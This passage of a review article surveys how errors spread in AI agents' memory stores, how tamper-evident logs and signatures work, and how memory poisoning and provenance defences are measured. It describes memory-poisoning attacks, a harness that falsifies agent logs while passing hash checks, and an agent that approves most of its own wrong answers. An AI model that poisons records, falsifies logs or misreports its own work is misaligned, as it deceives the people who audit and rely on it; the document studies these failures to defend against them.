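The threshold of one in eight also held for the real facts. In runs that began with one false note in ten, it correctly predicted whether the false share would rise or fall in 353 of 360 cases. In a small comparison set with invented facts, it did so in 39 of 40. Always guessing the more common direction might also have scored well, depending on how many runs went each way.

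A more serious limitation is that the experiment retrieved notes at random, whereas many memory systems search for the notes most similar to the question. When Chen and colleagues switched to similarity search, the share of runs ending with mostly false notes fell from 53% to 3% for stores that began with one false note in ten, and rose from 93% to 100% for stores that began with nine. These figures come from only two models. In a preliminary check, the search had returned the same eight notes on 59 steps in a row, so the agent's new notes could not influence it. The agent had almost stopped rereading its new notes, and the original notes determined the outcome. In a store whose notes differ more in wording, new notes might well displace old ones in the search results, and the agent could begin rereading its own additions again.

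### Four attempts to stop the spread

As a first remedy, Chen and colleagues added notes known to be true. They varied how many they added over the 150 steps, and whether they did so at the start, at even intervals or at the end. The table shows the share of runs that ended mostly false, which was 47% with no added notes.

| True notes added | At the start | Evenly | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
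| 5 | 20% | 27% | 40% |
| 15 | 20% | 33% | 40% |
| 45 | 7% | 20% | 47% |

Adding five true notes at the start cut the rate by more than half, but adding 45 at the end did not reduce it. Dilution explains part of the difference. Adding one true note to a store of *n* notes multiplies the false share by *n*/(*n* + 1). Fifteen true notes added to a store of 10 therefore reduce the false share to 10/25, or 40%, of its previous value, while the same 15 added to a store of 145 reduce it only to 145/160, or 91%. Early notes also influence every later answer.

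Each cell in the table comes from only 15 runs, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain. The 47% was low by chance, since 79% of runs in the larger set ended mostly false. The ranking of the schedules is more reliable, because early notes also worked best, and late ones worst, when the researchers repeated the comparison with 220 runs for each schedule.

The second remedy was a consistency check, which admits a new note only if it agrees with the majority of the store. This helped or made no difference in mostly accurate stores, but in mostly false ones the false share rose to about 99% for every model. In such stores, the check rejects the notes that could correct the errors. Suppose nine notes on valve B give 80 °C and one gives 60 °C. If the agent concludes that the valve sticks at 60 °C, the check rejects this correction because most notes disagree with it, but admits another note giving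 80 °C. Chen and colleagues don't claim that their result applies to the real systems that also weigh how recent or useful a note is.

The researchers also gave the agent a line containing its previous answer, without making its input longer overall. This seemed to help when the stored notes were mostly accurate, though on one of the three sets of topics the benefit was too inconsistent to meet the researchers' own standard. When the notes were mostly false, the agent did equally well with or without the line. This is not surprising, since the previous answer came from the same notes and added no outside information.

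Finally, the researchers marked notes with their source, expecting the agent to use the marks to discount doubtful notes. Fewer runs ended with mostly false notes, but only when the marks tended to match the truth. A mark that appears equally often on true and false notes gives the agent no reason to trust one over the other, and the agent's own notes were about as accurate as the notes it had read. The researchers also expected more informative marks to help more, but this steady trend broke down in all five models when they added marks that only partly matched the truth.

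These stores were also a hard test for provenance, because knowing which notes are copies can't help much when most of the original judgments are wrong. If the agent had ignored every note it had written itself, it would have been left with the original ten, nine of which were false.

### Errors that agents make by themselves

Chen and colleagues planted the first errors in their stores, whereas *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) studies errors that nobody planted. The agent in this study answered 1,534 questions by writing database queries. For each question, it retrieved the four most similar past cases, wrote a query, judged whether the query was correct without ever seeing the right answer, and stored the case with that verdict.

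The agent judged its own queries leniently, approving 90% of the correct ones but also 76% of the incorrect ones. As a result, many of the cases it later consulted were wrong but marked as correct. The agent got 32% of new questions wrong when none of the retrieved cases was mislabeled in this way, and 61% wrong when all four were.

The researchers use these figures to model a loop. Let *e* be the agent's error rate and *p* the share of approved cases that are really wrong. Then

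*p* = 0.76*e* / (0.76*e* + 0.90(1 − *e*)) and *e* = 0.32 + 0.38*p*.

The first equation gives the share of approved cases that are wrong, and the second gives how those wrong cases affect later answers. If the agent starts with an error rate of 32%, then 28% of the cases it approves are wrong. These raise the error rate to 43%, and then 39% of newly approved cases are wrong. As this repeats, the share of wrong cases settles at about 45%, close to the 42% the researchers observed. Unlike in Chen and colleagues' experiment, the errors level off well short of taking over.

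Feedback may not have produced all of this, because the researchers didn't assign wrong cases to questions at random. The agent retrieves cases that resemble the new question, so if it got those cases wrong, the new question may be hard for the same reason. The pattern did hold separately among easy, medium and hard questions, but difficulty can still vary within such broad groups.

A store in which 42% of approved cases are wrong doesn't by itself show that earlier errors caused later ones. The agent without a memory got 47.6% of the questions wrong. If the same lenient judge had marked its answers, about 43% of the approved ones would have been wrong, even though no stored case had influenced them.

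A second experiment gives better evidence that false approval does harm. Asadolahi and colleagues withdrew approval from cases that showed signs of failure, such as a query that crashed, returned nothing, or searched for a name that wasn't in the question. About 90% of these cases were wrong. The agent, its instructions and the order of the questions stayed the same. The agent's average accuracy rose from 54.0% to 56.9%, with gains of 1.9 and 3.9 percentage points in the two runs.

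### Does a second opinion help?

Having a stronger model check the notes may not be enough. Asadolahi and colleagues tried this on a store of factual answers by Claude Haiku 4.5, which had approved 31% of its own wrong answers. Two OpenAI models that graded their own answers approved 41% and 54% of their wrong ones. The researchers compared the checkers by how closely their verdicts matched the truth and how closely their mistakes matched Haiku's.

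The strongest OpenAI model tested was only a modest judge of the truth, with a correlation of 0.29, and its mistakes correlated with Haiku's at 0.31. Combining three OpenAI judges didn't solve the problem, because when all three agreed, they were right only 21% of the time. The models needed a check that didn't share their misunderstandings. A checker that looked up outside evidence did far better. Its verdicts correlated with the truth at 0.76, and its mistakes had almost no correlation with Haiku's.

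Agents also often fail to notice when a stored note has gone out of date. Chen and colleagues cite a benchmark on which the best models recognised an invalidated memory only about 55% of the time.

### What becomes of a single distorted note

Jiang and colleagues, who traced natural failures to the stages of an agent's memory, also planted errors. They took questions that their system had answered correctly, altered the notes it needed to answer them, and let it finish the conversation, merging and updating notes as usual. Rerunning a conversation can change answers by chance, so in a parallel run they only reordered the sentences in the same notes. The difference between the two runs shows the effect of the error.

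When a fact in its notes was replaced with a plausible false value, the system answered 45% of the questions wrongly, compared with 2% in the parallel run. When the fact was removed instead, it answered 28% wrongly, compared with 3%. This fits the earlier point that a false note can be worse than a missing one. At the end of the conversation, 80% of the false values were still in the notes. The system cited the distorted note as evidence in 97% of the wrong answers that followed from such changes.

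A distortion raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when no other note or picture in the store supported the right answer, but by only 10 when one did. Independent records protect an agent much as a second test of the valve would protect the engineer. The protection would presumably be weaker if the agent had copied the false value into several notes, but Jiang and colleagues planted only one error at a time.

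When the system was asked to check its own memory for these distortions but wasn't told that its answer was wrong, it found no fault in two thirds of the cases. When it was told, it usually blamed its reasoning instead of the note, because the note seemed to support the answer. This kind of check tests whether an answer fits the notes, so it can't reveal an error that appears in both.

### How rewriting loses detail

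Memory systems also lose information when they merge and shorten notes. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, the system answered 45% of the questions wrongly after a merge dropped a needed fact, compared with none in the parallel run. There were only 11 such cases, so the true rate could be quite different. The researchers caused these losses deliberately too, though updating notes also caused some of the natural failures they had traced.

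Small losses add up if an agent keeps rewriting the same note. In a made-up example, if each rewrite has a 95% chance of keeping the condition "when the line is dry", the condition has only a 36% chance of surviving twenty rewrites. An agent can restore lost details by going back to the original note, but not if it works only from its latest summary.

Jiang and colleagues included questions about conflicts in a conversation, which often depend on a small detail. Two systems that searched the original conversation answered 63% and 67% of these questions correctly, while three that stored rewritten notes answered 32% to 35%. The systems differed in other ways, so rewriting may not explain the whole gap. But when Jiang and colleagues let their own system repair its notes, including by going back to the conversation, its score on these questions rose from 46% to 73%.

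Over all the questions, these repairs corrected 94 of the system's 467 wrong answers but turned 44 of its 1,244 right ones wrong, because the system could not identify which answers needed repair.

### Do stored notes help at all?

Despite these failures, agents usually perform better with notes, so designers have a reason to keep them. The benefit was small in Asadolahi and colleagues' experiment, where 54.0% of questions were answered correctly with a self-graded memory and 52.4% without one. Wang and colleagues found larger benefits when they let agents practise on one set of tasks and then tested them on another. They used three models and three kinds of task: household chores described in text, online shopping and simple science experiments. In all nine combinations, agents that kept logs of past work did better than agents with no stored experience, as did agents that kept rules and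 summaries drawn from those logs.

Logs worked better than rules in seven of the nine combinations and about equally well in the other two. Keeping both was sometimes worse than keeping either alone. The table shows the share of science tasks completed. In the last row, the agent keeps only logs but can use them to write guidance for each task, which it then discards.

| What the agent keeps | Llama-4-Scout | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Gemma-4-31B |
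|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9% | 27% | 44% |
| Logs | 20% | 44% | 52% |
| Rules and summaries | 19% | 34% | 47% |
| Both | 7% | 36% | 56% |
| Logs, with temporary guidance | 31% | 53% | 54% |

Temporary guidance did better than logs alone in all nine combinations. Keeping the logs and discarding the guidance is nearly the reverse of Harman's advice to people, which was to keep the conclusion and let the reasons go. An agent has far more room to store its reasons than a person does, and it can work out the conclusion again when a task calls for it. But the comparison doesn't show that discarding the guidance helped, because this agent also learned from past results which kind of guidance to write and when to use none.

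Discarding guidance also doesn't rule out error reproduction, because the logs still record what the agent did while following it.

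## How can altered or planted records be detected?

The engineer can't delete a false note about valve B until she knows it is false. A prankster can open her notebook at night and change 60 °C to 80 °C, or he can leave a forged supplier's sheet on her desk so that she writes down 80 °C herself. Changing a finished record is tampering, and so is misleading its author into writing a false one. But in the second case, the line is in her own handwriting and nobody has touched the page since. If she checks the notebook's integrity, meaning whether its entries are still as their author wrote them, she will find nothing wrong.

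### A chain of fingerprints

Programmers use a hash function to detect later changes. It turns a text of any length into a short number, called its fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and with a good function, nobody knows a practical way to find a different text with the same one. In a hash chain, the program computes each entry's fingerprint from that entry and the previous entry's fingerprint.

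A toy rule computes each entry's fingerprint by multiplying the previous fingerprint by 7, adding the temperature in the new entry, and keeping the last three digits. The first entry has no predecessor, so the rule uses 0 as the previous fingerprint.

| Entry | Calculation | Fingerprint in the notebook | Correct fingerprint if 60 becomes 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Valve A sticks above 75 °C | 7 × 0 + 75 = 75 | 075 | 075 |
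| 2. Valve B sticks above 60 °C | 7 × 75 + 60 = 585 | 585 | 605 |
| 3. Valve C sticks above 90 °C | 7 × 585 + 90 = 4185 | 185 | 325 |

If the prankster changes only the temperature of valve B, the engineer recalculates from the first entry, gets 605 where the notebook has 585, and knows the trouble starts at entry 2. If the prankster also replaces 585 with 605, entry 3 no longer fits, because its fingerprint should now be 325. To hide one change, he has to recalculate every fingerprint from that entry onward. This toy rule is easy to cheat because it ignores the words, but real functions cover every character. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system for controlling what AI agents may do. The system also numbers each entry, so a check can distinguish a missing entry from an altered one.

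If the prankster recalculates everything, the notebook is consistent again. The engineer can then detect the change only by comparing the notebook with a fingerprint that he couldn't reach. If she sent the last fingerprint, 185, to a colleague the evening before, she can see that it has since changed to 325. Such an outside copy, called a checkpoint or anchor, protects only the entries written before it. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces chained fingerprints to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping, and notes that a related kind of log, Certificate Transparency, already operates across the internet.

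A reasoner can check her notes for tampering by comparing them with a checkpoint, a copy saved before anyone could have altered them. For example, she might have copied a test result from her notebook onto a card before a prankster got at the notebook. If the two match, that can restore the confidence in the result that she lost when she feared tampering. The comparison can't correct a mistake in the original test, because both copies would contain it.

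### What a signature adds

A hash chain doesn't show who wrote the entries. For that, the engineer can use a digital signature. She uses her private key to compute a number from the text. Anyone with the matching public key can check that this number fits the text, and the check fails if even one character has changed. The prankster can compute new fingerprints for a rewritten notebook, but he can't sign it as hers without her private key.

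She needs the chain as well as signatures, because if she only signs each page separately, he can tear one out and the signatures on the others remain valid. If she uses both, he can't forge a page, and removing one from the middle leaves a gap.

A valid signature shows only that someone with the key signed the text, so anyone who has copied the key can sign forgeries that pass the check. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) lists the secrecy of the keys among the assumptions of its defence for agents' memory. In that system, the program that runs the agent holds the keys and signs what the agent writes, so if someone misleads the agent into writing a false note, the note still gets a valid signature.

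### Sealed records that are false or incomplete

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Hearsay* that a sealed record can still be false. They added a hash chain to the log of aider, a programming agent. They then altered its harness, the program that passes messages between the model and its tools and writes the log, so that it falsified the log as it ran. The harness left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

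Logs can also be incomplete without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool request at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of runs, 19 of 28 logs looked complete but lacked requests that the model had made, for this reason or one similar to it.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that examining a record more closely can't make up for missing entries. For example, an engineer's notebook might record two tests of valve B, with the valve sticking in both. She wants to know whether it stuck in every test she ran. She may have run only those two, or she may have run a third, in which the valve turned freely, and never written it down. The notebook would be identical in both cases, including every fingerprint and signature. Any rule that uses only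 the notebook must therefore give the same verdict in both, so she can't safely use one to conclude that the valve stuck every time.

Refuting such a claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. If the test rig's controller has its own log, and it shows even one test in which the valve turned freely, the claim is false. To support the claim, she needs a log that would have recorded any such test. Zhao also warns against reading too much into a gap. If the controller's log for that week is lost, the missing entry isn't evidence that the test did or didn't take place.

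Designers of tamper-evident logs often concede that the logs may be incomplete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) promises that nobody can change, delete or reorder logged events without detection, but lists completeness as "an explicit non-goal". According to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), people who rely on an operator's own log still have to trust the operator, even if the log is tamper-evident.

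### Careful readers and second writers

When Risko and colleagues altered people's lists, the people rarely noticed, and AI models also do poorly at detecting altered records. Dai and colleagues made one careful change in each of 115 agent logs and asked three models and a panel of people whether each copy was altered.

| Reader | Called altered logs altered | Called clean logs altered |
|---|---|---|
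| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Suppose someone has altered 5% of a company's logs. When Claude, the best of these readers, flags a log, the log is still genuine about two times in three, because genuine logs are so much more common. When Claude doesn't flag a log, the chance that it was altered falls only from 5% to about 2.7%. The models also overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, how many of the passages they quoted as support rested on something other than the agent's own words.

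Dai and colleagues got much better results by having their test environment keep a second record, a ledger of everything that passed between the harness and the model. A program compared this ledger with the harness's log to find exchanges missing from the log and invented entries, which appeared only in the log. Using rules fixed before the runs, the program caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean logs. Zhao notes that an outside log also exposed all 28 of aider's false logs.

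Few agents have such a second record. In an audit of 16 agent frameworks, Dai and colleagues found none that kept a log an outsider could check without trusting the program that wrote it. (A language model did the auditing, though a model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and also found no such log.)

A second writer, such as a camera over the engineer's desk, doesn't help against the forged supplier sheet, because it would only confirm that she copied 80 °C correctly from the sheet. To find the error, someone has to check where the sheet came from.

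### False entries in agents' memory stores

Planting false or harmful entries in an agent's memory store is called memory poisoning. Researchers measure it by how often the planted entries make the agent do what the attacker wants. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) summarises two well-known tests. In one, from 2024, the attack succeeded at least 80% of the time even though fewer than one record in a thousand was false. In the other, from 2025, it succeeded 76.8% of the time. These attacks were designed to succeed, so the rates measure how vulnerable the tested agents were, not how often agents in ordinary use encounter such entries.

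In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of six classes of attack on agents' memory. They found that agents that wrote and retrieved notes more readily were easier to exploit. However, an agent that seldom writes or reads notes gets little use out of them. They also found that existing defences against malicious instructions in an agent's input didn't cover attacks on its memory.

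One way to defend a memory store is to score each new entry by how trustworthy its content looks. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) reports a test of such a defence on 151 candidate entries. The defence rejected 69 and gave the other 82 a perfect score, although most of those 82 (54) were attacks. The scores matched the defence's decisions exactly, but only because it used them to make those decisions.

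*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* explains that judging content works badly because a false entry can be trusted simply for sounding confident. It proposes scoring the source as well and using the lower of the two scores, so that good wording can't make up for a doubtful source. For example, if an unknown website gets 0.3 and the wording of its claim gets 0.95, the entry gets 0.3.

### What defences cost when nobody is attacking

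Most of what an agent stores is harmless, so a filter that rejects a small share of good entries can reject many more good entries than bad ones. If one entry in a thousand is false, a filter that rejects 90% of false entries and 2.2% of true ones will reject 90 false entries and about 2,200 true ones out of 100,000, so 96% of its rejections are mistakes.

The 2.2% comes from a real test. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, ran four simple defences on five long conversations that contained no attacks, three times each:

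- A filter for suspicious phrases never fired.
- A check on the source of each message never fired either, but it couldn't have, because the conversations had no information about sources.
- A model that screened each message before the agent stored anything blocked 9 of 2,250 messages, the same three in each run.
- A model that judged each memory when the agent retrieved it dropped 169 of 7,650, or 2.2%. Because the agent retrieved ten memories for each question, 14.9% of questions lost at least one.

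A reviewer examined 50 of the dropped memories and found good reason to drop only two, and the author had to decide both of those cases. Of the other 48, 26 were relevant to the question. Only three of these removals turned a right answer into a wrong one. The study detected no overall loss of accuracy, but it was too small to rule out a loss of two or three percentage points.

The retrieval filter probably misfired so often because it received only a short extracted sentence, without the question or the message the sentence came from. The engineer would also struggle to identify suspicious entries in her notebook if someone read her single lines from it. Bhowmik suggests giving the filter both the question and the original message, but hasn't tested this.

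Other defences can disrupt ordinary tasks far more. Bhowmik cites an earlier test in which false alarms from a detector for malicious instructions cut the share of ordinary tasks that GPT-4o completed from 69.0% to 41.5%. The less disruptive defences in Bhowmik's own study may be weak, since he didn't test whether they stop any attacks.

### Recording where a note came from

Recording a note's provenance, or where it came from, can limit the damage when someone has misled its author, because a note that names a forged source is easy to find and withdraw. But "came from" can mean several things. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, distinguishes nine relations between items in an agent's history, grouped into four families.

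| Family | Relations | How to establish them | In the valve case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | supports, contradicts, invalidates | Compare the contents (invalidation also needs authority and dates) | Her test result supports the line |
| Derivation | derives from | See whether one text is a reworking of the other | She copied the card from the notebook |
| Cause | triggers, depends on | Usually, rerun the process without the item | Without the sheet, she would have written a different figure |
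| Procedure | uses, generates, updates | Usually, read the log | She opened the sheet and then wrote the line |

A record can influence a conclusion without supporting it. For example, a forged sheet might cause someone to write that a valve sticks at 80 °C but give no real support to that claim. A log of what she opened would show that she had used the sheet, but not whether it had influenced her or whether it was right.

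The survey also classifies links by who or what recorded them. The program running an agent can log a link automatically, a person or model can infer it afterwards, or the agent can declare it, for instance by citing a source. The survey ranks declared links as the weakest, because an agent can cite a page that doesn't support its claim or omit one that it used. So a source line that an agent writes under its own note deserves less trust than the program's log of what the agent had just read. Chen and colleagues' finding applies here too: source marks help only if they tend to match the truth.

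The survey found little sign that existing systems protect their provenance records against tampering. Its corpus isn't exhaustive, but its finding agrees with the audit by Dai and colleagues.

Ouyang and Hou's defence tracks provenance by giving each entry a signature and a list of the earlier entries that influenced it, with a weight for each. An entry connected through strong links to an untrusted outside source keeps the label "untrusted", however often the agent summarises it. The agent may still recall the entry but may not use it to justify a sensitive action such as a payment.

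Ouyang and Hou compared this design with signatures alone on three types of attack. Without a defence, all three succeeded. Signatures alone stopped the attack whose false entries lacked a trusted signature, but not the two whose entries carried the agent's own valid signature. Adding source tracking stopped all three. They call signatures "necessary but not sufficient". The test followed a fixed script in which each attack either always worked or never did, so it shows which mechanism blocks which attack, but not how often attacks would succeed in real use.

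The weights are the weak point, because a person or program has to estimate how much one text influenced another. In one test, the weight started at 0.9 and each further rewriting cut it by 30%, which leaves about 0.22 after five links. A system that ignores links below 0.3 would therefore lose track of the source. A lower threshold would let the system trace the source through more rewritings, but would presumably also mark more harmless notes as untrusted.

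### Can a reasoner recognise its own work?

If an agent could tell its own writing from other text, it could reject entries that someone else had added to its records. The evidence that language models can do this is mixed. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) reviews several studies in which models identified their own text, including one that found an internal pattern researchers could adjust to make a model claim or deny authorship. But in *Know Thyself?* (2025), most models scored below 90% when asked whether they had written a text. If one text in ten was a model's own, it could have scored 90% by always answering no. When asked which of ten models had written a text, they did little better than chance.

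A model may still process its own text differently without being able to report this. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured how uncertain models were about each next piece of text. In one comparison, each of five models was less uncertain when reading its own writing than when reading another model's. The difference was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and grew with size. At about 70 billion, it was roughly equivalent to having 10% to 33% fewer equally likely continuations.

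Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (October 2025) announced experiments on a related question, whether a model can tell which words it meant to say. Lindsey describes them in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). He showed a Claude model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but replaced its answer with a random word, such as "bread". When he then asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually replied that the word was an accident.

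Lindsey then repeated the test, but added the pattern of internal activity that represents "bread" while the model was processing the original sentence. The model accepted the word as its own more often and made up a reason for having thought of bread. Adding the pattern for an unrelated word didn't account for the effect, and adding the "bread" pattern only after the word had appeared didn't produce it. So the model seems to have used some trace of what it had been about to say, instead of judging only from the text whether the word was a likely answer.

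Lindsey ran this test on 50 pairs of sentences and words and found the strongest effect in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In a separate test, he told models that he might plant such a pattern and asked them to report it. With the best settings, Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the planted idea about 20% of the time, and it never reported one when there was none. When he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed. He calls the ability highly unreliable and the setting unnatural.

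Later studies found something similar in other models. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, planted ideas in the earlier context of a model with 32 billion parameters. The model reported them only 0.3% of the time by default, but 39.9% after reading a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, with few extra false alarms. Mahowald (2026) found that open models often detected that something was wrong but misnamed it, guessing common words such as "apple". An agent with this ability would have enough reason to check a record, but wouldn't know what the record should contain.

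None of this is likely to help an agent with old notes. Lindsey's test took place within one conversation, where traces of the model's earlier processing were still available. An agent that opens a file from last month has only the text, so at best it can judge whether the text reads like something it would write. Even perfect recognition wouldn't protect it from notes that someone misled it into writing, because it did write them. For example, the engineer who copied 80 °C from the forged sheet would correctly recognise the line as her own.
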